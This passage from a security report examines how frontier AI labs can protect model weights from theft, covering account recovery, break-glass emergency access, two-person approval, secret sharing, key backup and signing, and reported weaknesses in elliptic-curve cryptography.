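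The number of people with access probably increased the risk. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to the model, and that a leak was "bound to happen". Far fewer people should be able to reach the weights themselves. RAND's limits at SL3 are 20 to 100 people.

### Whether other layers would stop a recovered login

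A weak account recovery process is a problem, but it may not be enough by itself to let an intruder steal the weights. At a lab with controls like Anthropic's, an intruder who gets a new token in an employee's name would still need an approved computer and a colleague's approval, and would then have to get a very large file past a limit on outgoing data.

The argument is sound if each of these layers would still hold after the login failed, but many organisations run several of them through the same identity provider. Anthropic mentions single sign-on, in which one login opens many systems, but doesn't specify in the main text of its report which layers depend on it. The dependencies below are therefore typical of such systems and aren't findings about Anthropic.

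- A colleague's approval usually depends on the identity provider, because the colleague logs in through it to approve the request. Someone who can recover both accounts can make the request and approve it.
- A device check depends on how a computer gets onto the approved list. If an employee can add a new laptop after logging in, an intruder can too. If the lab puts a secret key in the laptop's hardware and hands it over in person, the intruder needs that laptop.
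- Time limits usually rely on the identity provider to end a session. They shorten an intrusion, but they do nothing to check who is logged in.
- Monitoring can work independently if it keeps its own records and alerts people who can respond without the affected accounts. It fails if the intruder can log in as an administrator and switch it off.
- Limits on outgoing data don't depend on a login if the lab builds them into hardware. If they are software settings, they depend on the accounts of the people who can change them.

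Suppose a help desk can replace any employee's token and approve a new laptop. The layers would look like this:

- weights = employee's login AND approved laptop AND colleague's approval
- employee's login = employee's token OR help desk
- approved laptop = existing laptop OR help desk
- colleague's approval = colleague's token OR help desk

If each of three requirements can be met by deceiving the help desk, an intruder needs no other method. Deceiving it three times is harder than deceiving it once, but the attempts aren't independent, since a story that works on one agent will probably work on another.

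RAND's test requires a lab at SL3 to have two independent security layers, each of which should stay secure even if every other layer has completely failed. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight. Testers examine each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. To apply the test to account recovery, an assessor can assume that the identity provider will authenticate anyone the attacker chooses, and then check which layers remain.

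In the help-desk example, none of the three would survive. A laptop with its own hardware key could, as long as the help desk can't issue a replacement. A hardware limit on outgoing data would too.

The limit on data may be the most valuable of these layers, because it works even if nobody recognises the impostor. A thief may not need all two terabytes of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, because a version compressed to four bits per weight would take up only 500 gigabytes and can still perform well. To be safe, RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is no more than a tenth of the full size, or 200 gigabytes in this example.

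RAND gives the example of letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. An intruder with one recovered account would then need almost 17 years to copy 200 gigabytes, but only four months with 50 accounts. RAND also suggests limiting the combined output to 1% of the model's size per year. Under that limit, copying 200 gigabytes would take ten years, however many accounts the intruder had.

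Some of the experts RAND consulted considered limits on outbound bandwidth extremely useful and easy to work with, while others said they don't work and would severely disrupt legitimate research. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal weights undetected. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic was still enforcing the limits through its network as of February 2026, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

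A delay can also protect the approval step. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, RAND explains, an attacker with several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The same delay would help against an attacker who had taken over several employees' accounts through account recovery, if someone else reviews the request during that time.

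An easier improvement would be to show the approver when the requester last replaced a token. If the replacement was yesterday, the approver could call the requester or visit their desk before agreeing. The lab could also automatically block access to the weights for a few days after any account recovery. Either measure would make the approval less dependent on the identity provider, which cannot detect that it registered the wrong person's token.

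The layered-defence argument therefore works best against an intruder who has recovered one ordinary researcher's account. It is much weaker if the account belongs to an administrator who can approve devices, change data limits or reset other people's tokens. Such an administrator may never need to open the weights, so a lab that counts only the people with direct access could overlook the account.

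## Emergency access to weights

Break-glass access is an emergency route around the normal login or approvals. It is often a powerful administrator account that isn't assigned to any one person. An intruder who gets into that account may be able to bypass both the tokens and the approvals that protect the weights.

Most published advice on emergency access comes from large technology companies describing ordinary computer systems. It shows what a lab could do, but it isn't evidence that any lab does the same with model weights. Google owns a frontier lab, but its published account covers its production services in general, so it isn't evidence either.

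### When normal access fails

Microsoft lists several situations that call for an emergency account. The identity provider may be down, or a mobile network failure may stop administrators from receiving their login codes. The last administrator may have left the company. Two-party control can also cause a lockout if every administrator needs approval to use their powers and nobody is left who can give it.

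Emergency access can fail at the same time as normal access. Facebook (2021) described an outage that began when a maintenance command, meant to check spare network capacity, disconnected all its data centres. Engineers lost both their usual access and their separate backup network. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, describes a failure of the company's internal password manager in 2012. The system had run for five years without an outage, and the engineer on call had never dealt with one. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, but the combination to the safe was stored in the password manager. Recovery eventually "required a power drill". Nobody had checked whether the emergency route depended on the system it was supposed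 to restore. An access graph would have shown this dependency as a loop.

Staff at an AI lab might need emergency access to repair the identity provider, to act when approvers can't be reached, to restore a service that runs a model, or to stop a model that is causing harm. In most of these cases, nobody needs to read or copy the weights.

### Stopping a model without reading its weights

Engineers can stop a model without revealing its weights, either by ending the programs that run it or by cutting its network connection. If someone stops a model by mistake, customers lose the service for a while, or a training run loses the work since its last saved copy. The lab can recover from that, but it can't get back a stolen copy of the weights. It can therefore let many people stop a model quickly while keeping very strict rules for reading the weights.

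The table shows one way a lab could divide these powers.

| Power | Who could hold it | Second person's approval | Worst result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model or cut its connection | Engineers on call and security staff | Not needed | An outage or lost training time |
| Restart an approved version | Engineers on call | Needed | A harmful model runs again |
| Repair the identity provider | A few administrators, with a sealed credential | Needed, outside the failed system | An intruder registers tokens in other people's names |
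| Read or copy weights | A few named custodians | Always needed | Permanent loss of the weights |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. It leaves each organisation to decide which commands this covers. It also repeats NIST's caution that requiring two people can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. Stopping a harmful model at night seems to be such a case, so a lab that adopts the rule could exempt the command to stop a model.

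Google is stricter about shutting down a service, which it counts as a risky command that needs a second person's approval. That makes sense for a company whose customers depend on its services all day, but an AI lab may reasonably prefer an unnecessary outage to a delay in stopping a dangerous model.

To separate the two powers, a lab has to control what each command can do. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the Google book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend small commands that each do one thing. A stop command could take the name of a running job and end it. An administrator with an open command line can run almost any command, including one that copies files. Google therefore makes most staff work through "safe proxies", programs that run only a fixed list of commands on their behalf. Thiergart and colleagues similarly prohibit interactive coding in the isolated areas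 that hold the weights.

Even a narrow command can leak the weights if the lab designs it carelessly. A stop command that saves the computer's memory for later study could put a readable copy of the weights in an ordinary file. A restart command that lets the user choose the destination could send the weights to a computer that an intruder controls. The lab can avoid this by allowing restarts only on approved machines and having software load the weights, so that the engineer never handles them.

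An intruder could also cause an outage in the hope that staff will grant emergency access to the weights. An outage alone should therefore never justify that access.

### The break-glass procedure, step by step

The procedure starts when someone declares an emergency, ideally someone other than the engineer who will use the access. For its more sensitive services, Google requires each request to cite an ongoing production emergency. Barrett and colleagues recommend linking requests to a numbered incident record that software can check, so that nobody can get access by typing a random number. If the outage has also taken down the incident records, the lab needs a paper log or another independent record.

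Next, staff open the sealed credential. Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency accounts and storing their hardware tokens or other credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts should use a different login method from administrators' usual one, so that a single fault doesn't disable both methods. They also shouldn't depend on another identity provider or an employee's phone.

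A sealed token gives little protection if the account has an easier recovery route. Microsoft tells organisations to check at least every 90 days that nobody has linked an emergency account's second factor or password reset to a personal device or personal details. If such a link went unnoticed, an intruder could reset the account through an employee's phone without taking the token from the safe.

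Emergency accounts have sometimes had weaker logins than ordinary ones. According to Truesec's *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure*, organisations often exempted them from MFA and relied on a long password. Microsoft began requiring MFA on its main administration sites in October 2024. Pothuraju and Akinbade (2024) confirmed on Microsoft's support forum that the requirement covers emergency accounts. Yet Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop page, advises exempting at least one account from MFA. A lab that followed this advice could have an emergency account that has a weak login or doesn't work when staff need it.

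An older emergency account may also still have a second factor that was set up before its passkey. Microsoft (2026) announced that users would be able to register a passkey as their first MFA method, in a rollout starting in November 2026. Previously, they had to set up another method first, such as text messages. An assessor should check whether anyone removed the text-message option after adding the passkey.

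Emergency credentials have to last long enough to be useful in an outage. In the book's chapter on recovery, Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. But a longer life also makes the credentials more valuable to a thief, so the safe that holds them becomes more important.

The engineer then needs approval from someone who can give it without the failed system. The safe can be set up to require that approval. Microsoft's workshop page recommends storage that takes several people to open. If one person has the key and another has the combination, both must take part even when every computer is down. If the second person can only be reached by phone, the caller should use a number already on file, as a help desk should.

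Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most sensitive services, with one exception for lockouts. The keys for that exception are kept in offline, tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records everything the user does with them. A lab may need a similar exception to repair its login system, but the exception shouldn't extend to the weights.

It can also matter where staff use emergency access. Barrett and colleagues recommend allowing some of it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. An intruder who has stolen a credential would then also have to get into the building. Google's *Emergency Response* describes engineers going to such rooms after losing access to the corporate network.

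The lab should limit what emergency access covers and how long it lasts. Google's temporary grants usually last less than a day. For medical records, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes limiting emergency access to the smallest set of records relevant to the patient's condition. Similarly, an engineer repairing the login system doesn't need access to the weights.

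Experts disagree about whether emergency accounts should have permanent powers. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that they should only be able to request temporary access, which several people must approve. Microsoft recommends permanent administrator powers for its emergency accounts, because the usual process for activating those powers could lock everyone out. Microsoft's approach seems necessary for at least one account that can repair the identity provider. For the weights, the case for temporary access is much stronger, because the lab can usually wait for an approver.

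Other people need to know as soon as someone uses the credential. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators by email and text message every time someone logs in to an emergency account. These alerts are especially important because Microsoft also advises exempting the accounts from login rules that might block them in an emergency. Google warns in its chapter on recovery that the usual chat service may be down or an attacker may be reading it, and that many telephone conference systems now depend on the internet. At least one alert should therefore use a channel that the emergency account can't disable.

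After the emergency, the lab should replace the credential, change the PIN and the safe's combination, and close every session. It also needs to check for accounts, tokens and permissions that someone added during the emergency and could use later.

The last step is a review. Microsoft advises organisations to keep the logs and check whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then whether the person did only what the situation required. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google usually has the user's own team do this review, because colleagues can tell when someone keeps opening things they don't need. A central security team looks for attacks that spread across several teams.

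Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that might review emergency access at a weekly meeting, but a lab should start reviewing any access that could reach the weights the same day. The logs may also be incomplete, since a knowledgeable insider can often hide what they did in an open command-line session, whereas narrow commands leave a clearer record.

### How two approvals can become one

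Suppose a lab requires both its research lead and its security lead to approve any copying of the weights. Each approves with a hardware token, and one identity administrator can enrol a new token for either of them.

- copying = research lead's approval AND security lead's approval
- research lead's approval = research lead's token OR identity administrator
- security lead's approval = security lead's token OR identity administrator

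Substituting the last two lines into the first gives:

- copying = (research lead's token AND security lead's token) OR identity administrator

The identity administrator can enrol a token in each lead's name and use both tokens to approve the copying. The log will show approvals from two senior people, although neither knew about the request. On the websites that let researchers approve their own requests, one person was both the member and the owner, whereas here the administrator can impersonate two separate approvers.

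Suppose each of the three people has a 1% chance per year of having their access taken over, independently of the others. If the administrator could not replace tokens, an intruder would need both leads' tokens, and the chance of a break-in would be 0.01% per year. The administrator's power to replace them raises that chance to about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times as high.

An emergency account with full control of the identity provider can usually enrol tokens too. Even if a lab has strong approval rules for weights, someone could therefore bypass them by opening the one safe that holds the account's credentials.

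The main remedy is to divide authority over recovery. In the example, one administrator could replace only the research lead's token and a second administrator only the security lead's. An intruder would then need to take over at least two people's access, and the intruder's chance of success falls to about 0.04% if the second administrator also has a 1% risk of being compromised. Neither administrator should be able to change this division alone, or appoint new approvers.

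The approvers shouldn't be able to replace each other's tokens either. If the research lead can replace the security lead's token, the research lead can supply both approvals without an administrator's help.

The temporary block on access after account recovery, suggested earlier, should cover approvals too. For example, someone with a new token might have to wait three days before approving access to weights. The system that stores the weights should enforce this delay using its own record of each approver's token. If the identity provider enforces it, the administrator may be able to switch it off.

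Whenever a token is replaced, the lab should also notify its owner and the other approvers. These notices have to go through a channel that the administrator doesn't control.

These remedies make legitimate approvals harder to get. If a lab has only two approvers and one loses a token, no request can be approved for three days. The lab could instead have five approvers and require any two, but then ten pairs could approve a request instead of one. The lab has to balance the risk of delay against giving an intruder more people to target.

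A lab can also make the approvals independent of the identity provider. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among the approvers, so that none of them has enough of it to act alone. An administrator can't recreate a missing part by enrolling a new token, but the lab needs a plan for lost parts.

Two approvals can also fail together for reasons unrelated to recovery. Barrett and colleagues note that if both approvers use the same type of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the other. They suggest also confirming risky requests on a separate, well-protected phone. An approver may also feel unable to refuse a manager standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting the approver refer the decision to a security team afterwards, but that may be too late for weights, so approvers need an easy way to refuse or delay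 a request on the spot.

### The case for easier emergency access

The main objection to these precautions is that they prolong outages. Cloudflare had two major outages in late 2025, one of which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that both times, the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed.

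Cloudflare later made emergency access easier. Previously, only a handful of people could use it, and it covered few tools. By spring 2026 the company had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people had practised using them in a drill. Facebook, by contrast, judged after its outage that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither published an estimate of how much its security measures had slowed recovery.

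Strict rules can also drive staff to workarounds. An engineer who expects to wait hours for approval might leave a session open overnight, share a token, or keep a copy of the weights on a less protected server. These shortcuts are more dangerous than an official emergency route because they trigger no alert and nobody reviews them. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that engineers without a good test system will use the live one, and that staff who use break-glass access every day stop treating it as unusual.

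A lab can answer much of this objection by separating the power to stop a model from the power to read its weights. It can give hundreds of engineers the power to stop the model, and good tools for diagnosing faults and restarting services, without letting any of them read the weights. Cloudflare's changes are a useful guide for those tools, but they don't justify letting more people copy the weights.

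The separation won't cover every emergency. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write a safe command in advance for every failure, and an engineer may need full control of a computer that has the weights in its memory. The lab can often clear the memory and withdraw the decryption key before the engineer starts work. If the fault appears only while the model is running, the engineer may need access to the weights and should have to wait for the usual approvals.

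Waiting for approval to access the weights could be harmful, particularly if hospitals or other essential services depend on the model. The lab can reduce the harm by having an older or less sensitive model ready to take over. Users would get somewhat lower quality for a few hours, but the lab's engineers would be under less pressure to bypass the approvals.

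## Recovering encryption keys and replacing signing keys

A lab that withdraws a decryption key during an emergency has to be able to recover it afterwards, because the encrypted copy of the weights is useless without it.

A lab needs to back up any key that decrypts weights, but it often does not need to back up a signing key, because it can revoke a lost one and create another. The main exception is a signing key whose public half is built into equipment that is hard to change, such as a chip that checks a server's software at start-up. Replacing such a key may mean replacing the equipment, so its owner needs a backup.

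A lab can also keep a second copy of the weights, encrypted under an unrelated key. If the lab loses one key, it can still decrypt the other copy, but a thief could use either key to decrypt the weights.

### Backing up a key that stays inside its device

An HSM never releases its keys in readable form. This protects them from theft, but if the device breaks, any key that no other HSM holds is lost. Organisations therefore load the same key into several HSMs, preferably in different buildings. To copy a key, the first HSM encrypts, or "wraps", it under a second key called a wrapping key, and another HSM that holds the same wrapping key can unwrap it. The wrapped file can be stored on an ordinary disk because it is useless without the wrapping key.

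The backup is then only as safe as the wrapping key, which organisations commonly split among several people's smart cards. Cloud services work similarly. Customers of Microsoft's Managed HSM download an encrypted recovery file and choose how many of their own keys are needed to open it, with a minimum of two. Microsoft says it can't open the file, so attackers can't get in through its support staff.

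Splitting the wrapping key protects the backup but not everyday use. A server that runs the model normally asks the HSM to unlock the weights, and the HSM agrees if the request comes from an authorised account. In the notation of the access graphs:

- readable weights = encrypted file AND (authorised account OR rebuilt wrapping key)

An intruder who recovers the authorised account never needs the smart cards.

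### How secret sharing works

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. It turns a secret into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. If two different polynomials of that degree passed through the same k points, their difference would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most k − 1 with k roots, which is impossible.

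For a 3-of-5 scheme, the dealer (the person or device that makes the shares) picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret s and chooses the other two coefficients at random:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each of five people receives one point on the curve. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, so every value is equally likely and the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. Real keys need a very large prime, but 17 is enough for an example.

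Let the secret be 6, with a = 3 and b = 5. The five shares are:

| x | 6 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 32 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 |
| 4 | 98 | 13 |
| 5 | 146 | 10 |

Any three shares are enough. For the first three, the formula that recovers the secret is:

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 42 − 45 + 9 = 6

Suppose a thief has only the first two shares. The formula becomes s = f(3) − 3, so the secret is 6 if the missing share is 9, 7 if it is 10, and so on. All 17 secrets remain possible, each matching exactly one value of the missing share. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, the two stolen shares make no secret more likely than it was before, and more computing power doesn't help the thief.

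The scheme doesn't detect a wrong share. If the third person hands over 10 by mistake, the formula gives 7, and the lab has a useless key with no indication of who made the error. Later versions add a check on each share. Whoever combines the shares ends up with the whole key, so the lab should combine them inside an HSM rather than on a laptop.

Unlike replacing a token, replacing shares doesn't disable the old ones. When a shareholder leaves, the lab can draw a new parabola through the same secret and hand out five new shares, but any three of the old shares can still rebuild the key. The lab has to destroy old shares until fewer than three remain, or re-encrypt the weights under a new key.

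### Choosing how many shares to require

Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others. With a 3-of-5 scheme, the lab loses the key if at least three shares go missing:

P(lost) = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways three shares can be missing, and the 5 is the number of ways four can be missing. The same formula with 2% gives a chance of about 0.008% that a thief collects three shares. The table compares other thresholds.

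| Shares needed, out of five | Key lost | Key exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (five full copies) | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.00008% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.0000003% |

Three is a good compromise with these made-up figures. A lab that has another usable copy of the weights might prefer four, because losing the key would do less damage.

The exposure is low only if thieves must find the shares one at a time. An administrator of a working HSM may be able to order a fresh backup and hand out five new cards. If an intruder can get through that administrator's account recovery 2% of the time, the chance of exposure rises from 0.008% to about 2%, or roughly 260 times as high. The same happens if the shares are files in five employees' work accounts and one help desk can reset all five. An assessor should therefore ask who can make new shares as well as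 who holds the current ones. The HSM can be set up to require several cards before it makes a new backup.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented public example of shared custody is the root signing key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A chain of signatures starting with this key lets computers check that nobody has altered the DNS's answers. The non-profit organisation ICANN manages the key through an affiliate.

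ICANN keeps the key in HSMs at two secure sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers" from the internet community. The officers' smart cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home the metal key to a box. Activating an HSM takes three of the seven cards. Another seven volunteers hold cards that protect the backup, and rebuilding it takes five of those cards.

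The higher threshold for the backup makes sense because someone with the backup and enough cards could load the key into a device elsewhere, while using the HSM requires getting into a guarded building. ICANN can also accept a greater risk of losing the backup, because HSMs at two sites already hold the key.

The officers hold a ceremony about four times a year to sign the next few months' working keys. Staff follow a written script, a witness records each step and its time, and ICANN streams the event and publishes the video and logs. Different employees control the safe with the HSMs and the safe with the cards, so no employee can access both the HSMs and the cards alone. An outside auditor reviews the process.

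In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone its key-signing ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it. Two months later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling. Several sent their metal keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while volunteers watched remotely. The staff signed enough working keys for nine months, so that nobody would have to repeat the arrangement soon. The exception was public and well recorded, but for a day ICANN had the keys of volunteers who are meant to check it. A lab needs to decide in advance what it would do if the people holding its key shares couldn't travel.

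Although the root key is used only for signing, ICANN backs it up carefully because computers all over the world store its public half. ICANN first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because data had suggested that some networks weren't ready. A lab's signing keys rarely have so many computers relying on them, so the lab can usually replace them much faster.

Most of the ceremony would suit a key that protects model weights. A lab may not want to broadcast the ceremony, but it can record it and invite an outside auditor. The volunteers are harder to replicate, because the people who hold shares of a lab's key would probably all be employees who answer to the same executives and may use the same help desk.

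### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used the key to sign forged login tokens for Microsoft's mail service, so they didn't need a victim's password or second factor.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its findings in 2024. Several controls were missing:

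- Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company replaced such keys by hand and had stopped doing so after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys.
- The key was for personal accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft checked passes let it work for organisations' accounts as well.
- Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion. The US State Department did, using detailed logs that cost customers extra at the time.

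The board called the intrusion preventable and said other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key leaked through a file saved when a system crashed, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key.

The outage shows how a signing key becomes hard to replace. Microsoft had reason to fear the replacement process, so a key that should have lasted five years lasted seven. A lab that regularly replaces its signing keys through a tested, automatic process has much less to fear from replacing one in an emergency.

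Microsoft has since reported that it moved these keys into HSMs that create and replace them automatically, and moved the signing service for personal accounts to isolated machines with encrypted memory. It has also made more logs available at no extra charge. Microsoft is reporting on its own progress, but these changes address the failures that the board identified.

A lab's identity provider uses signing keys to issue the tokens that let users into other systems. A thief who steals one of these keys can forge tokens without logging in or recovering an account. A lab that only watches for account recoveries would miss the theft. It can detect the theft by comparing the tokens its systems accept with the identity provider's login records, which will have no login matching a forged token.

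### A lab that replaced a certificate as a precaution

OpenAI gave a public example of signing-key replacement in April 2026. Attackers had planted malicious code in Axios, a widely used software library, and OpenAI's automated process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran that code. The process had access to the signing certificate for apps including ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI, the missing control was a rule limiting the process to fixed, known versions of the software it used.

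OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but treated it as compromised and replaced it. It gave Mac users until 8 May to update, after which older versions might stop working.

The month's delay was a compromise, because revoking the certificate immediately could have stopped the apps of people who had done nothing wrong. The case involved apps, not model weights.

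### Signed models and email identities

A lab can also sign the model itself, so that anyone who loads it can check that nobody has changed the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a digest of every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Changing even one weight changes a digest, so the check fails. A valid signature proves where the files came from, but not that the model is safe.

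OpenSSF's tool accepts ordinary signing keys and certificates. It also works with Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to keep a signing key at all:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub.
2. The signer's computer creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the temporary public key to the signer's identity, which is often an email address.
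4. The computer signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Anyone checking the model specifies which identity and which identity provider they expect, and the software compares them with the certificate.

The signer has no long-term key to lose, back up or have stolen. But the account now does the key's job:

- valid signature = login to the signer's account
- login to the signer's account = (token AND PIN) OR email recovery

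An impostor who gets through email recovery can sign an altered model, and it will pass every check. The signature therefore depends indirectly on the security of a mailbox, but neither the model nor its signature shows that access to email was enough to sign it.

The public log gives some protection, since the real signer can watch it for signatures they didn't make. It helps only if someone is watching and users can learn of a bad signature before they load the model. The certificate expires within minutes, but this doesn't limit the damage much, because the signature stays valid as long as the log shows it was made before the certificate expired.

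A lab can reduce the risk by signing under the identity of an automated build system instead of a person's email address. An intruder then has to change what the build system does, and a second person can review that change. For its most important models, the lab could require two signatures from identities that no single administrator can recover.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Every signature described so far relies on mathematics that attackers can't undo in a reasonable time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They now plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several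 years from now, and critical systems will move earlier.

The newer standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. They use different mathematics, and Anthropic says the weaknesses don't affect them. NIST (2026) also remains confident in them and advises organisations to start with their high-risk systems. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other government bodies say in a joint statement that the discoveries don't pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

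The unnamed algorithm matters a great deal for hardware tokens, and most outside attention has been on P-256, a common kind of elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses short keys and small signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic software, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

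Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, wasn't convinced that the list reflected a new attack. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and an older alternative, large RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without one.

That was a good objection on 2 December, but newer evidence makes Valsorda's reading more likely. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, and will show a full-page warning for sites that still depend on one. Google is unlikely to have given website owners such a short deadline without good reason. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that a reliable source said P-256 had been broken. Schneier doesn't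 know the details, and points out that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the attack.

Some people would go further. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was briefed on the discovery and advises assuming that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Valsorda treats RSA and P-384 only as possible stopgaps.

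Shamir's scheme doesn't depend on this mathematics, because fewer shares than the threshold contain no information about the key. But a lab may have encrypted each share, or the backup itself, with RSA or an elliptic curve. It can encrypt them again with a newer method, but that won't protect a copy that someone has already taken. Similarly, if a lab sent weights between data centres over a connection protected only by a weakened curve, someone who recorded the transfer might eventually read them without logging in.

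### Whether hardware tokens are affected

Nobody has said publicly that the discoveries affect hardware tokens, but they probably do if P-256 is weakened, because many tokens sign with it. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) uses the example of the YubiKey, a popular token made by Yubico. Every model in the YubiKey 5 series supports P-256, but only those with firmware 5.6 or later support P-384, and owners can't update the firmware.

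To exploit the weakness, an attacker would have to get the token's public key and calculate the private key from it. The public key isn't secret, but it usually isn't published. The login server stores it, and Petersson notes that it may also end up in backups or logs. The calculation may still take an enormous amount of computation, so on the public evidence the danger is greatest for a few very valuable accounts, clearly including those with access to frontier model weights.

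A successful attack would be harder to notice than account recovery because it would involve no help desk call, new registration or notification. The intruder could sign in as the employee while the employee still had the token. The forged signature could even include the flags that normally record a touch and a PIN.

For most staff, a fake login page is a bigger risk than an expensive attack that perhaps a few organisations could carry out, so none of this is a reason to go back to passwords and text messages. Petersson still considers the YubiKey one of the best defences against phishing, and advises treating P-256 as suspect and replacing it according to a plan, without panic.

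A post-quantum replacement isn't ready for ordinary use. Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* opened to testers on 3 November 2026 with a new device that contains a different security chip. The device supports the new signature standard, but Yubico offers it only for evaluation. Until production versions are available, a lab could move its most sensitive accounts to P-384, if the tokens and the login server support it. Each employee would have to register again, because a token can't convert an existing key from one algorithm to another.

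Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether their deadline covers staff tokens. It would be reasonable to expect it to cover tokens for the most important accounts, but the joint statement refers only to "our own systems".

### Replacing every token at once

Replacing every employee's token within months puts unusual pressure on the staff and procedures that routinely handle individual replacements. A lab with 5,000 employees, each of whom loses a token about once every five years, would normally handle 1,000 replacements a year, or about 19 a week. If it also replaced every token within 26 weeks, it would have to enrol another 192 people a week, ten times the usual number.

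Most of these people won't need account recovery, because they can log in with the old token and register the new one. But if 2% of staff miss the deadline because they were ill, were on leave or didn't read the message, 100 people will be locked out on the day the lab switches off the old tokens. The help desk would normally see about four in a day. Under that pressure, agents may start skipping checks, and an impostor who says "my new token never arrived" will sound like everyone else who is locked out.

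The lab can spread the load by giving each team a different deadline. Postponing the deadline for everyone is riskier, because the old tokens keep working longer and an intruder can attack those instead. Valsorda makes the same point about signatures, which are secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Hurst explains that adding a new root certificate prepares computers for the change, but every computer that still trusts the old root remains exposed to certificates forged under it.

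Mass replacement also weakens some of the safeguards suggested earlier. Showing an approver that the requester has a new token is useful when new tokens are rare, but during a mass replacement nearly everyone has one. Staff will also expect messages about new tokens, which makes a fake message more believable. The lab could show the approver whether the new token was registered using the old token, a desk visit or account recovery, and treat only recovery as a warning sign.

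For people who can reach the weights or approve access to them, the old token may not be good enough proof for registering a new one. An intruder who has calculated the old token's weak key could use it to register their own token. The lab can have these employees register in person, as Transport for London did with 27,000 people's passwords. Registering 50 people at one desk would take perhaps two or three days.

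If new tokens can't approve anything for three days, replacing every approver's token on the same morning would block all approvals for those three days, and someone would be tempted to waive the waiting period. With five approvers and any two required, the lab can instead replace one token every three days and finish in about two weeks, with four people always able to approve.

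## Testing recovery and auditing a lab's claims

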